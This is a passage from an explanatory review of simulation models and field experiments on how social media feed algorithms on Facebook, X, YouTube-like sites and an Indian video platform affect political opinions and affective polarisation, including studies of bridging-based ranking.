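| 4 | 4 | 5 | +0.5 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | +2.0 | 0.95 (the maximum) |

In simulations where people interacted only with their neighbours, identities stayed weak. Törnberg and colleagues call this the fluid state. As people gained more freedom to choose their contacts, one identity became very strong, then several, and finally all four. In this solid state, identities are strong and groups are uniform.

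The researchers then took away people's free choice of contacts again, one contact at a time. Identities stayed strong even when people had much less choice than when those identities had first become strong, and the strongest survived even when people had only neighbours left. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

The feedback rule explains why one identity can stay strong while the others stay weak. Suppose one identity has reached a strength of 0.95 and the other three have fallen to 0.05. A person with the strong identity has two neighbours who share it and six who don't. The two give her 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 1.81, and the six take away only 6 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.29 because their own identities hardly matter to them, so her identity stays strong. If everyone had started at 0.05, the same eight neighbours would have given her slightly negative feedback and kept her identity weak.

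If societies worked like this, making social media less divisive would not undo the division it had caused. But the result depends on how often people swap places at random. The hysteresis was clear with a 2% chance of swapping but began to break up at 0.5%. Nobody knows which setting is closer to a real society, so the model gives a reason to worry about irreversible change but little basis for predicting it.

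The model also doesn't cover sorting. Each person has only one identity, so party can't become linked to religion, diet or taste in music, and the researchers left that to future work. Törnberg's 2022 model covers sorting but keeps the importance of party constant. The two models are not simple to combine because they make different assumptions about online contact. Technology in the earlier model connects people only with those who share their identity, while in the 2022 model it connects them with random strangers from both parties. Törnberg and colleagues argue that real platforms do both. A private Facebook group or a Reddit forum can build a shared identity, and Twitter can then bring its members into conflict with outsiders.

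Neither model measures dislike, although both papers are about affective polarisation. The models produce aligned traits or strong identities, and the papers rely on other research, such as Mason's, for the claim that these make people hostile.

### Sorting that began before social media

American survey data show the pattern that the models are meant to explain, but it appeared too early for social media to have started it. Facebook did not open to the general public until 2006, and Fiorina's figures on abortion show that Democrats and Republicans began to draw apart on that issue in the early 1990s. *The attitudinal space framework* analysed 17 questions from the American National Election Studies about feelings towards the parties, their candidates, and liberals and conservatives, and found that the two parties' supporters moved away from each other between 1988 and 2008.

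This rules out social media as the original cause, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism. National television and cheap long-distance travel also bring people into contact with strangers, and either could have started to wear away local political cultures. Törnberg and colleagues describe new media as both an expression and a cause of a wider shift towards specialised, homogeneous groups. Social media might then have sped up a process already under way. Whether it did depends on the timing and size of its effect, which these simulations can't measure because their steps don't correspond to years and their settings don't come from measurements of real contact.

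A model can also match the rise in polarisation without identifying its cause, because several mechanisms could produce the same trend. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of increased social connectivity* describes a model that reproduced the rise seen in survey data just by giving people more social ties. It contained no political campaigns, economic changes or recommendation algorithms.

The models differ in their other predictions. Törnberg and colleagues expect polarisation to rise as political culture becomes national instead of local. If his 2022 account is right, Republicans in Mississippi and Texas should have become more alike as Republicans and Democrats within Mississippi grew apart. If people were only withdrawing into like-minded groups, regional differences could persist, because a group of like-minded neighbours could keep its local character.

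Even a clear match would not mean that society should return to its earlier, less sorted state. Törnberg told Hendrix that American politics in the 1950s and 1960s was less polarised partly because it excluded many issues, including some people's basic rights. There was still violence in the streets. Some of the later sorting may have come from parties taking sides in conflicts they had previously kept out of politics.

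## What happens when the algorithm is switched off or on

Models can show how a feed might divide people, but measuring how much real feeds do so requires experiments on their users. Comparing people who have different feeds would be misleading, because they may differ in other ways too. In 2023, users of X could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological one. Those who chose the chronological feed were older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for hard news. If they also held different political views, the feed might not have been the cause. Surveys that link extreme opinions to like-minded news have the same weakness, because people with extreme opinions also seek out such news.

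Random assignment removes this problem because it makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody has measured. A later difference that is too large to be luck must come from the feed. Some people ignore their assignment, but researchers usually still count them in their assigned group, because dropping them would let people's choices affect who is in each group again. This makes the measured effect smaller. If a feed shifts its users' opinions by 10 points, but a fifth of the people assigned to it never use it, the group's average shifts by only 8.

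### Three changes to Facebook's feed

Meta worked with outside academics to test changes to its Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, as saying that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, though he still called the studies rigorous.

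Volunteers joined through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, some had a chronological feed, some had a feed without reshared posts, and some saw less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) summarises the results.

| Effect on Facebook users | Chronological feed | No reshares | Less like-minded content |
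|---|---|---|---|
| Political content seen | +15% | almost −20% | slightly lower |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | +69% | −31% | −28% |
| Time on Facebook | −21% | −5% | no significant change |
| Affective polarisation | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested chronological feeds, expecting them to reduce polarisation, but found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge. The chronological feed did contain 43% less uncivil content on Facebook, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Participants with the chronological feed spent 37% more time on Facebook than the average American user, compared with 73% more for those with the usual feed.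 That is a drop of about a fifth, although Iyer's primer gives it as 73%. Some participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

Removing reshares from people's feeds cut the political news they saw by more than half, because most of it had arrived as reshares. Participants saw less from untrustworthy sources and ended up knowing less about the news, but they weren't measurably less polarised.

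The third experiment tested the idea of an echo chamber most directly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common echo chambers were. For the median American user, 50.4% of the content they saw came from like-minded sources and 14.7% came from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

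The researchers then reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% in the feeds of a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 people. They demoted these posts as strongly as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. Participants in this group typically saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the other group. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than posts from political opponents did. The participants also became more likely to respond to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

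Nyhan and colleagues tested for effects on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth was 0.056 and not statistically significant. It suggested that people's votes and views of the candidates had become slightly more consistent with their ideology, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped for. They also estimated 272 effects among particular kinds of people, such as those with extreme views or little political knowledge. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

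### How much the null results rule out

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the effect is zero. Cunningham (2023) complains that most discussion of the Meta studies asked whether there was an effect and ignored how large an effect the studies could have missed. All three estimates for affective polarisation were below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03. If ratings of the parties have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, 0.03 standard deviations is about half a degree on the feeling thermometer. By comparison, affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over four decades.

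Cunningham argues that social media's total effect could still be 10 or 20 times as large as the effect these experiments would measure. The experiments changed individual users' feeds but not their friends' feeds, left much of the political content in place, and surveyed users on average only about six weeks after the change. Multiplied by 20, an effect of 0.03 would become 0.6. But Cunningham calls the multiplier a rough attempt, and if the true short-term effect is zero, the multiplied effect is also zero.

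The chronological feed also showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which might have made them more hostile, but fewer uncivil posts, which might have made them less hostile. These effects could have cancelled out, but that can't fully explain the null results, because the other two experiments reduced content from untrustworthy sources, and the one on like-minded content also reduced uncivil posts.

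Nyhan and colleagues suggest simpler reasons. Political posts make up a small part of what people see on Facebook, people also hear about politics elsewhere, and it is hard to change anyone's mind during a bitter election. They also note that they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it for ethical reasons, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

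Comparing a new feed with the usual one can give misleading results if the usual one changes during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that this happened in the experiment by Guess and colleagues. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

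Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from early November 2020. The fall lasted until March 2021, so it overlapped with more than half of the experiment.

The objection bears most directly on the claim that the algorithm protected people from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less content from these sources in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (the table shows the same gap as a 69% increase relative to the algorithmic feed). If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them the algorithmic feed would have had 78 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed, instead of 59. The algorithm would still look protective, but the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%.

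This calculation is rough. The measures covered only part of the experiment, so 22% underestimates the gap. On the other hand, election misinformation may have surged at the same time, in which case 24% understates how much the measures removed. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues relied on ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted sources with at least two reports against them.

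In their original paper, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, which answers part of the objection. Both groups took part during the same autumn, so the comparison is fair for the algorithm Facebook was running then. But readers took the result as evidence about Facebook's normal algorithm, and the paper didn't mention that the algorithm changed halfway through the study.

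The emergency measures may also have hidden an effect on polarisation, but this is harder to tell. If they made the usual feed less divisive, a chronological feed had less room to improve on it. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that some of the other results might not hold in a repeat of the study, but their own data cover news viewing, not attitudes. They also point out that researchers register their plans in advance, while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed only for the duration of the study.

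### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments only took the algorithm away. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. Without X's cooperation, they paid American users to stick to one of X's two existing feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

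At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The study then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, which created two experiments. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 580 were assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 to stay. Among those who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 were assigned to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 to stay. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

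| Effect in standard deviations | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

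Switching the algorithm on had a significant effect on everything in the table except partisanship and affective polarisation. For example, 25% of the people who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on anything in the table.

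Three times as many people took part in the half of the study that switched the algorithm off as in the half that switched it on, so a small sample can't explain why switching it off had no effect. The estimate for switching it on is less precise, and the true shift in the combined index could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21.

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to see what the algorithm had shown people. Several hundred participants ran the extension, which saved the first 100 posts in each feed. A language model then labelled the posts.

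| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as posts in the other feed. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably because more than twice as many participants were Democrats as Republicans. But the algorithm boosted conservative posts more, and it replaced much of the news with activist and entertainment posts.

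Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' feeds, a larger change than the rise from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Yet Democrats' opinions hardly moved, and the shift in attitudes seems to have come from Republicans and independents. Seeing more conservative posts therefore doesn't seem to have been enough to change people's opinions. The posts may have persuaded mainly people already open to them, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

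### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm still affects what users see after it is switched off, because they keep following accounts it introduced. Suppose it introduces a user to five activists, and she follows them. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see their posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows.

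The researchers tested this by looking at which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. They also followed more political activists, and the entire increase came from conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on.

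The researchers also checked what the new algorithm users would see if they switched back to the chronological feed. It now contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the extra posts must come mainly from the accounts people followed.

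Another result fits this explanation. About 41% of the people who had newly switched to the algorithm viewed Zelensky unfavourably, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm before the study, the figure was 40% to 41% whichever feed they used that summer. After seven weeks, the newcomers resembled the long-standing users. But people's feeds before the study were not randomly assigned, so this resemblance could be a coincidence.

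It is less certain that the new accounts changed anyone's opinions. The algorithm's posts may have made some users more conservative first and then led them to follow accounts they agreed with. The result for followed accounts is also based on only 556 of the people who began with the chronological feed, since many participants didn't share their account names.

A competing explanation for why only one of the switches had an effect is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. Within each group, participants were randomly assigned to change feeds or keep the one they had, so each half of the study is a sound experiment, but the starting groups were not random. Using the chronological feed took a deliberate choice, and people who make that choice may react differently to an algorithm.

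Gauthier and colleagues gave extra weight to some participants so that the two groups matched in age, education and other recorded traits, and the results stayed much the same. They also found that people whose recorded traits resembled those of typical chronological users didn't react differently from others. Neither check covers unrecorded traits. Someone who turned off the algorithm because she likes to control what she reads might notice an influx of activists more than someone who had accepted the default. In that case, the same algorithm could have had little effect on most of X's users, even when they first started using it.

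The results also come from a particular period. The experiment ran after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has changed its ranking repeatedly since then.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

YouTube depends less on whom people follow, because it suggests the next video after each one. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube. The first three tested filter bubbles, using videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

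A participant answered questions about her opinions, and a week later she watched a first video that the researchers had chosen at random. The site then offered her four more. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video she had just watched, while in the balanced version two did. Someone who picked at random would therefore choose the same side three-quarters of the time in the slanted version and half the time in the balanced one. The participant could also skip, like or save videos. After five videos, she answered the questions again.

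Earlier experiments had usually made people watch a particular video. This shows how the video affects an average person, but many people would never choose to watch it. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned the recommendations and let participants choose which videos to watch, so they could measure the effect of a recommender system on people who were free to ignore it.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site. They did not substantially change policy opinions, hostility between the parties or trust in the media. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea by assigning people to a sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. It did not produce the expected change in attitudes either. The first video did affect moderates, so the method could detect some persuasion.

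Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, very short compared with years of using YouTube. The researchers say they can't rule out slow effects or effects on a small, vulnerable group. However, they tested recommendations that were more slanted than YouTube's own at the time, which makes it less likely that an evening of recommended videos changes ordinary users' views.

Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues with automated accounts that copied real people's viewing histories. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history. On X, a user who no longer wants to see the activists' posts has to unfollow them. If the effect on X lasted because of the accounts users followed, a site that relies on recent viewing may have a less lasting effect, although YouTube users can also subscribe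 to channels.

### Random posts for a million users in India

An experiment in India tested a more drastic change on far more people. Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like platform that has nearly 200 million users. The platform replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for one million users, while another four million kept the usual algorithm. The platform chose both groups, so the study didn't depend on volunteers, who may differ from other users. Kalra thinks the use of volunteers could be why the Meta studies missed some effects on people who are especially drawn to hateful posts.

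Kalra studied "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that software rated as hateful or abusive and that typically attacked India's Muslim minority. In the first month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer of these posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. They also saw about 14% fewer posts overall, which explains roughly half of the fall in toxic posts. The rest came from toxic posts making up a smaller share of what they saw.

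People with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but the proportion they shared of the toxic posts they saw rose by 18%. This increase came from the people who had previously seen the most toxic posts. Some of them searched for content the algorithm no longer showed them, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces sharing by only 0.16%.

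About 8,000 people answered the survey, and the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable. The survey was large enough to rule out a change of even one percentage point in an index of progressive views that averaged 14%. The algorithm affected these users' exposure to hatred much more than it affected their beliefs.

The result doesn't show what would happen if India banned personalised feeds, because only 0.5% of users had the new feed. As in a small A/B test, that was too few to give people who made hateful videos a reason to change what they made.

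### Leaving Facebook altogether

A user who switches off an algorithm still sees the accounts she followed because of it. Leaving the platform removes those too, and researchers have tested the effects of leaving by paying people to deactivate their accounts. The economist Matthew Gentzkow and his colleagues paid Facebook users to do this for a month before the 2018 US midterm elections. The average user of Facebook and its sister platforms spent 50 minutes a day on them in 2016, so leaving was a large change.

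People who left Facebook became happier and knew less about the news. An index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, and many later papers cite this as evidence that Facebook polarises people. Cunningham found that the largest change in the index came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook can easily change the answer to this question without changing anyone's opinion. Without the question, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. The two measures of affective polarisation didn't change significantly either.

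A larger experiment before the 2020 election, also led by Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The treatment groups deactivated their accounts for the last six weeks of the campaign. This had a small and non-significant effect on affective polarisation. People who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, but this result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues note that its direction matches their finding on X, where people who began using the algorithm became more conservative.

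Two studies outside the United States produced different results. During the 2022 French presidential election, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues offered about half of their 2,246 participants 80 euros to deactivate Facebook. Their paper, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), reports no overall effect on hostility towards political or social groups. The break from Facebook may have been weaker than intended, because only slightly more than a third of the people who were supposed to have left said they hadn't looked at their feed at all.

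They also recount a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, held around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. People who left Facebook that week became more hostile to other ethnic groups. The experimenters suspect that those who stayed online saw expressions of regret from members of these groups, while those who left talked about the war mostly with people from their own. If so, the effect of leaving depends on what replaces the feed. Someone who replaces Facebook with time among politically mixed friends may react differently from someone who replaces it with a partisan news channel.

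### What each experiment measured

The studies seem to conflict mainly when people describe them all as tests of "polarisation". Most measured both opinions and dislike of the other side, but some found a change in only one.

| Experiment | Opinions on issues and events | Dislike of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: chronological feed | no significant change in issue polarisation | no significant change |
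| Facebook, 2020: no reshares | no significant change in issue polarisation | no significant change |
| Facebook, 2020: less like-minded content | no significant change in extremity or consistency | no significant change |
| X, 2023: algorithm on | more conservative | no significant change |
| X, 2023: algorithm off | no significant change | no significant change |
| Copy of YouTube | little change on guns or wages | little change |
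| India: random posts | no difference in progressive views | – |
| Leaving Facebook, US, 2018 | mixed index fell | no significant change |
| Leaving Facebook, US, 2020 | fewer net votes for Trump, below the threshold | no significant change |
| Leaving Facebook, France, 2022 | – | no overall change |
| Leaving Facebook, Bosnia, 2019 | – | more ethnic hostility |

None of the experiments was designed to measure partisan sorting. Nyhan and colleagues came closest by examining whether people's opinions on different subjects were ideologically consistent.

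The two columns can differ because some attitudes are easier to change than others. In the summer of 2023, the investigations into Trump were fresh news, and many people were probably still forming a view. Someone who has disliked the other party for 20 years is unlikely to change her rating of it because her feed was slightly more conservative for seven weeks. Gauthier and colleagues give this as a possible reason why affective polarisation didn't change. But researchers did change it when they reranked posts in X's feed by how hostile they were to political opponents.

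Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes on either Facebook (Guess et al.) or X (Gauthier et al.). Only the X study tested switching it on, so the two sets of results agree more than they first appear to. Political posts also made up about half of participants' feeds on X, but only 13.5% on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram. The teams classified posts differently, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that X's algorithm had more opportunity to influence political opinions.

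A shift to the right also doesn't necessarily increase polarisation, since the parties would stay as far apart as before if everyone on X became more conservative by the same amount. But the study of X suggests that Republicans and independents moved while Democrats stayed where they were, which would leave Democrats and Republicans further apart on those issues. X's algorithm may therefore have slightly increased issue polarisation while leaving affective polarisation unchanged.

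## What happens when the algorithm promotes something else

Switching a feed to chronological order changes many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. A more precise test leaves the platform's algorithm running and moves only one kind of post. If randomly chosen people who see fewer hostile posts then feel differently about their opponents, the hostile posts are very probably the reason.

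### Changing a feed from inside the browser

A platform controls its ranking software but not the browser that displays the results. When someone opens X on a computer, X's server sends a batch of about 35 posts, five of them advertisements. A browser extension can intercept this batch before it appears on the screen and send the text to the researchers' server, which scores the posts, reorders them and sends them back. A few seconds later, the user sees what looks like an ordinary feed.

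People in the control group install the same extension. The posts in their feeds take the same route but come back in X's original order, so any delay affects both groups equally. The platform doesn't have to cooperate and has no say in what the researchers test. The main drawback is that the extension works only in a desktop browser, while most people read social media on their phones.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

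Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used this method on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. One language model picked out the political posts in each feed. Another, GPT-3.5, then checked each political post for eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
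- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. For example, a post might call the other party's voters liars whom nobody should befriend, believe or work with. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

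All 1,256 people who completed the study were Democrats or Republicans. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. How far a post moved depended on its position and how many hostile attitudes it expressed. A post in third place with four of the attitudes dropped about 120 places, which is more than the 94 posts the typical participant looked at in a day. In the other experiment, the extension added hostile posts. It had no access to X's full stock of posts, so it used ones that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same politics. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three.

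| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

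Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. The effects on anger and sadness seem to have been brief, because the groups did not differ significantly when the final survey asked about their emotions over the previous week. *Science* published the final version of the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. It reports no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans in how their feelings changed.

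This is good evidence that hostile posts make people colder towards their opponents, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The true gain in warmth from seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to at least three years of change in American attitudes. That comparison is generous, because the American trend has lasted for decades, whereas they measured their effect only until the day after the experiment.

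Oddly, adding 23% more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. Chance could explain this, since both estimates are imprecise. The added posts also came from the 100 most hostile ones available, and because X had recommended them to people with the same politics, many probably attacked the other party. The number of hostile posts may therefore be a poor measure of what people were exposed to.

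The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources found no such effect, possibly because it demoted posts based on who shared them. It demoted a like-minded friend's holiday photos as much as her attacks on the other party. Piccardi's team excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because those people's feeds contained too little politics, so the average X user would probably react less than the participants did.

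In the 2024 version, neither change significantly affected visits, time spent, likes or reposts, although people shown fewer hostile posts liked and reposted slightly less. *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, The Decoder's article about the *Science* version, reports that these people spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Both versions describe the same participants, so the difference presumably comes from the analysis. The 2024 version also found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than milder ones. If so, engagement ranking would favour hostile posts mainly because they are political.

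### How to calculate a bridging score

A platform that demotes hostile posts still has to choose what to show instead. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for new ranking algorithms and tested three of the entries, plus two of their own, on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Several of the five tried to find content that both sides value, an approach called bridging.

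One entry, Diverse Approval, used a language model to guess, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would seem to an average Democrat and to an average Republican. The bridging score was the lower of the two ratings, and a post needed at least 3 to qualify. The ratings below are invented.

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
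| Attack on a Republican senator | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Attack on a Democratic mayor | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Report on repairs to a flooded town | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking by the average rating would put both attacks above the report, because enthusiasm on one side makes up for dislike on the other. If posts are ranked by the lower of the two sides' ratings instead, the report comes first and neither attack qualifies. X also looks for approval from people who usually disagree when it selects Community Notes, the users' corrections added to misleading posts.

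The team's own two rankings judged a post's language instead. They used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped to fund this part of the study. The first, Uprank Bridging, averaged a post's scores for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for undesirable qualities:

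score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of the six good qualities, P covers rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a furious but well-argued post scores 0.5 for B, 0.6 for P and 0.2 for T, while a mild post scores 0.3 for B and zero for the others. The first ranking places the furious post higher, by 0.5 to 0.3, while the second places the mild post higher, by 0.3 to 0.1. Neither ranking takes into account what each party thinks of a post, so they bridge the divide only if people on both sides value the kind of language they promote.

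### Six months with five different rankings

The other two entries brought in new material. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that contradicted political stereotypes. Its designers gave the language model examples such as Texas producing more solar energy than California. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, on subjects similar to those the user already saw.

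The study included 9,386 people, with roughly 1,400 assigned to each ranking and the rest to a control group. The researchers measured affective polarisation with an index that combined the feeling thermometer with survey questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Another index measured people's recent experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing content that was "bad for the world".

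| Ranking | Affective polarisation (s.d.) | Reported experience (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** |
| All five combined | **−0.027** | **−0.038** |

Figures in bold are statistically significant. Two rankings each reduced polarisation significantly, but the study was too small to show that they worked better than the other three. The significant result for the ranking that demoted toxic posts, for example, doesn't prove that demoting those posts was what reduced polarisation.

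One part of the combined effect is a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which had averaged about 40 degrees. On its own, this fall is not significant at the 5% level. The gap seems to have narrowed because people became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, in about equal measure.

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Even Add News, which was designed to inform people, did not improve scores on a news quiz.

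The evidence that people's experiences worsened is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and the more outcomes a study tests, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. After a strict correction for ten tests, the change in experiences would still be significant, but the fall in polarisation would not.

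Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the worsening. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that surprising political posts can be unpleasant, and that strangers' posts may have replaced ones that users valued. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray adds that the team had no chance to test the rankings on users and improve them first. A feed can be less divisive without being less pleasant. Northwestern University (2026) reports that people enjoyed Bluesky more with the "diversified extremity" feed.

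### Time on the platforms

Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants used these sites on their computers for only a few minutes a day on average, so the changes amount to about 7% on Facebook and 11% on each of the others. Stray and colleagues take the rise on X as a sign that platforms don't always have to choose between profit and the public good. If X's ranking had already kept people there as long as possible, no outsider could have increased the time they spent there.

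These combined figures may cover only the two Jigsaw-based rankings, because the paper's supplement gives almost exactly the same figures for those two alone. The other three rankings started a month later, and the way the analysis matched people by date may have excluded them. The separate estimates for all five rankings average only 0.13 extra minutes on X. Diverse Approval, which selected posts by their appeal to both parties, reduced time on X by half a minute. The study therefore shows that some rankings can reduce hostility without driving people away, but not that bridging generally does.

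### Who stayed, and what the extension missed

More than 250,000 people started the recruitment survey, but only 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so comparing the groups is probably fair. But people who keep a research extension on their computers for months may not react like everyone else. They also leaned left, with 62% favouring the Democrats.

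The extension changed only part of what people saw. To qualify, participants had to do at least 30% of their social media reading on a computer, so some still did most of their reading in the usual feed on their phones. This probably makes the measured effect smaller than it would be if the new ranking applied everywhere.

Even so, 0.027 standard deviations is a very small effect, about as large as the margin of error in the three Meta experiments on Facebook. Those experiments could easily have missed a change of this size, so the two sets of results are compatible. Piccardi's effect was larger, perhaps because his team removed nearly all the hostile posts from feeds that had many.

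Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranking, because less polarised users would share hostile material less often and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. Earlier studies of how people learn from likes make this plausible. But people also learn to exploit a ranking. A campaign could add a personal story and a few respectful phrases to a misleading attack, and the language-based rankings would score it higher. Neither effect could appear in a study that changed the feeds of a few thousand people.

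### Accurate beliefs and agreement

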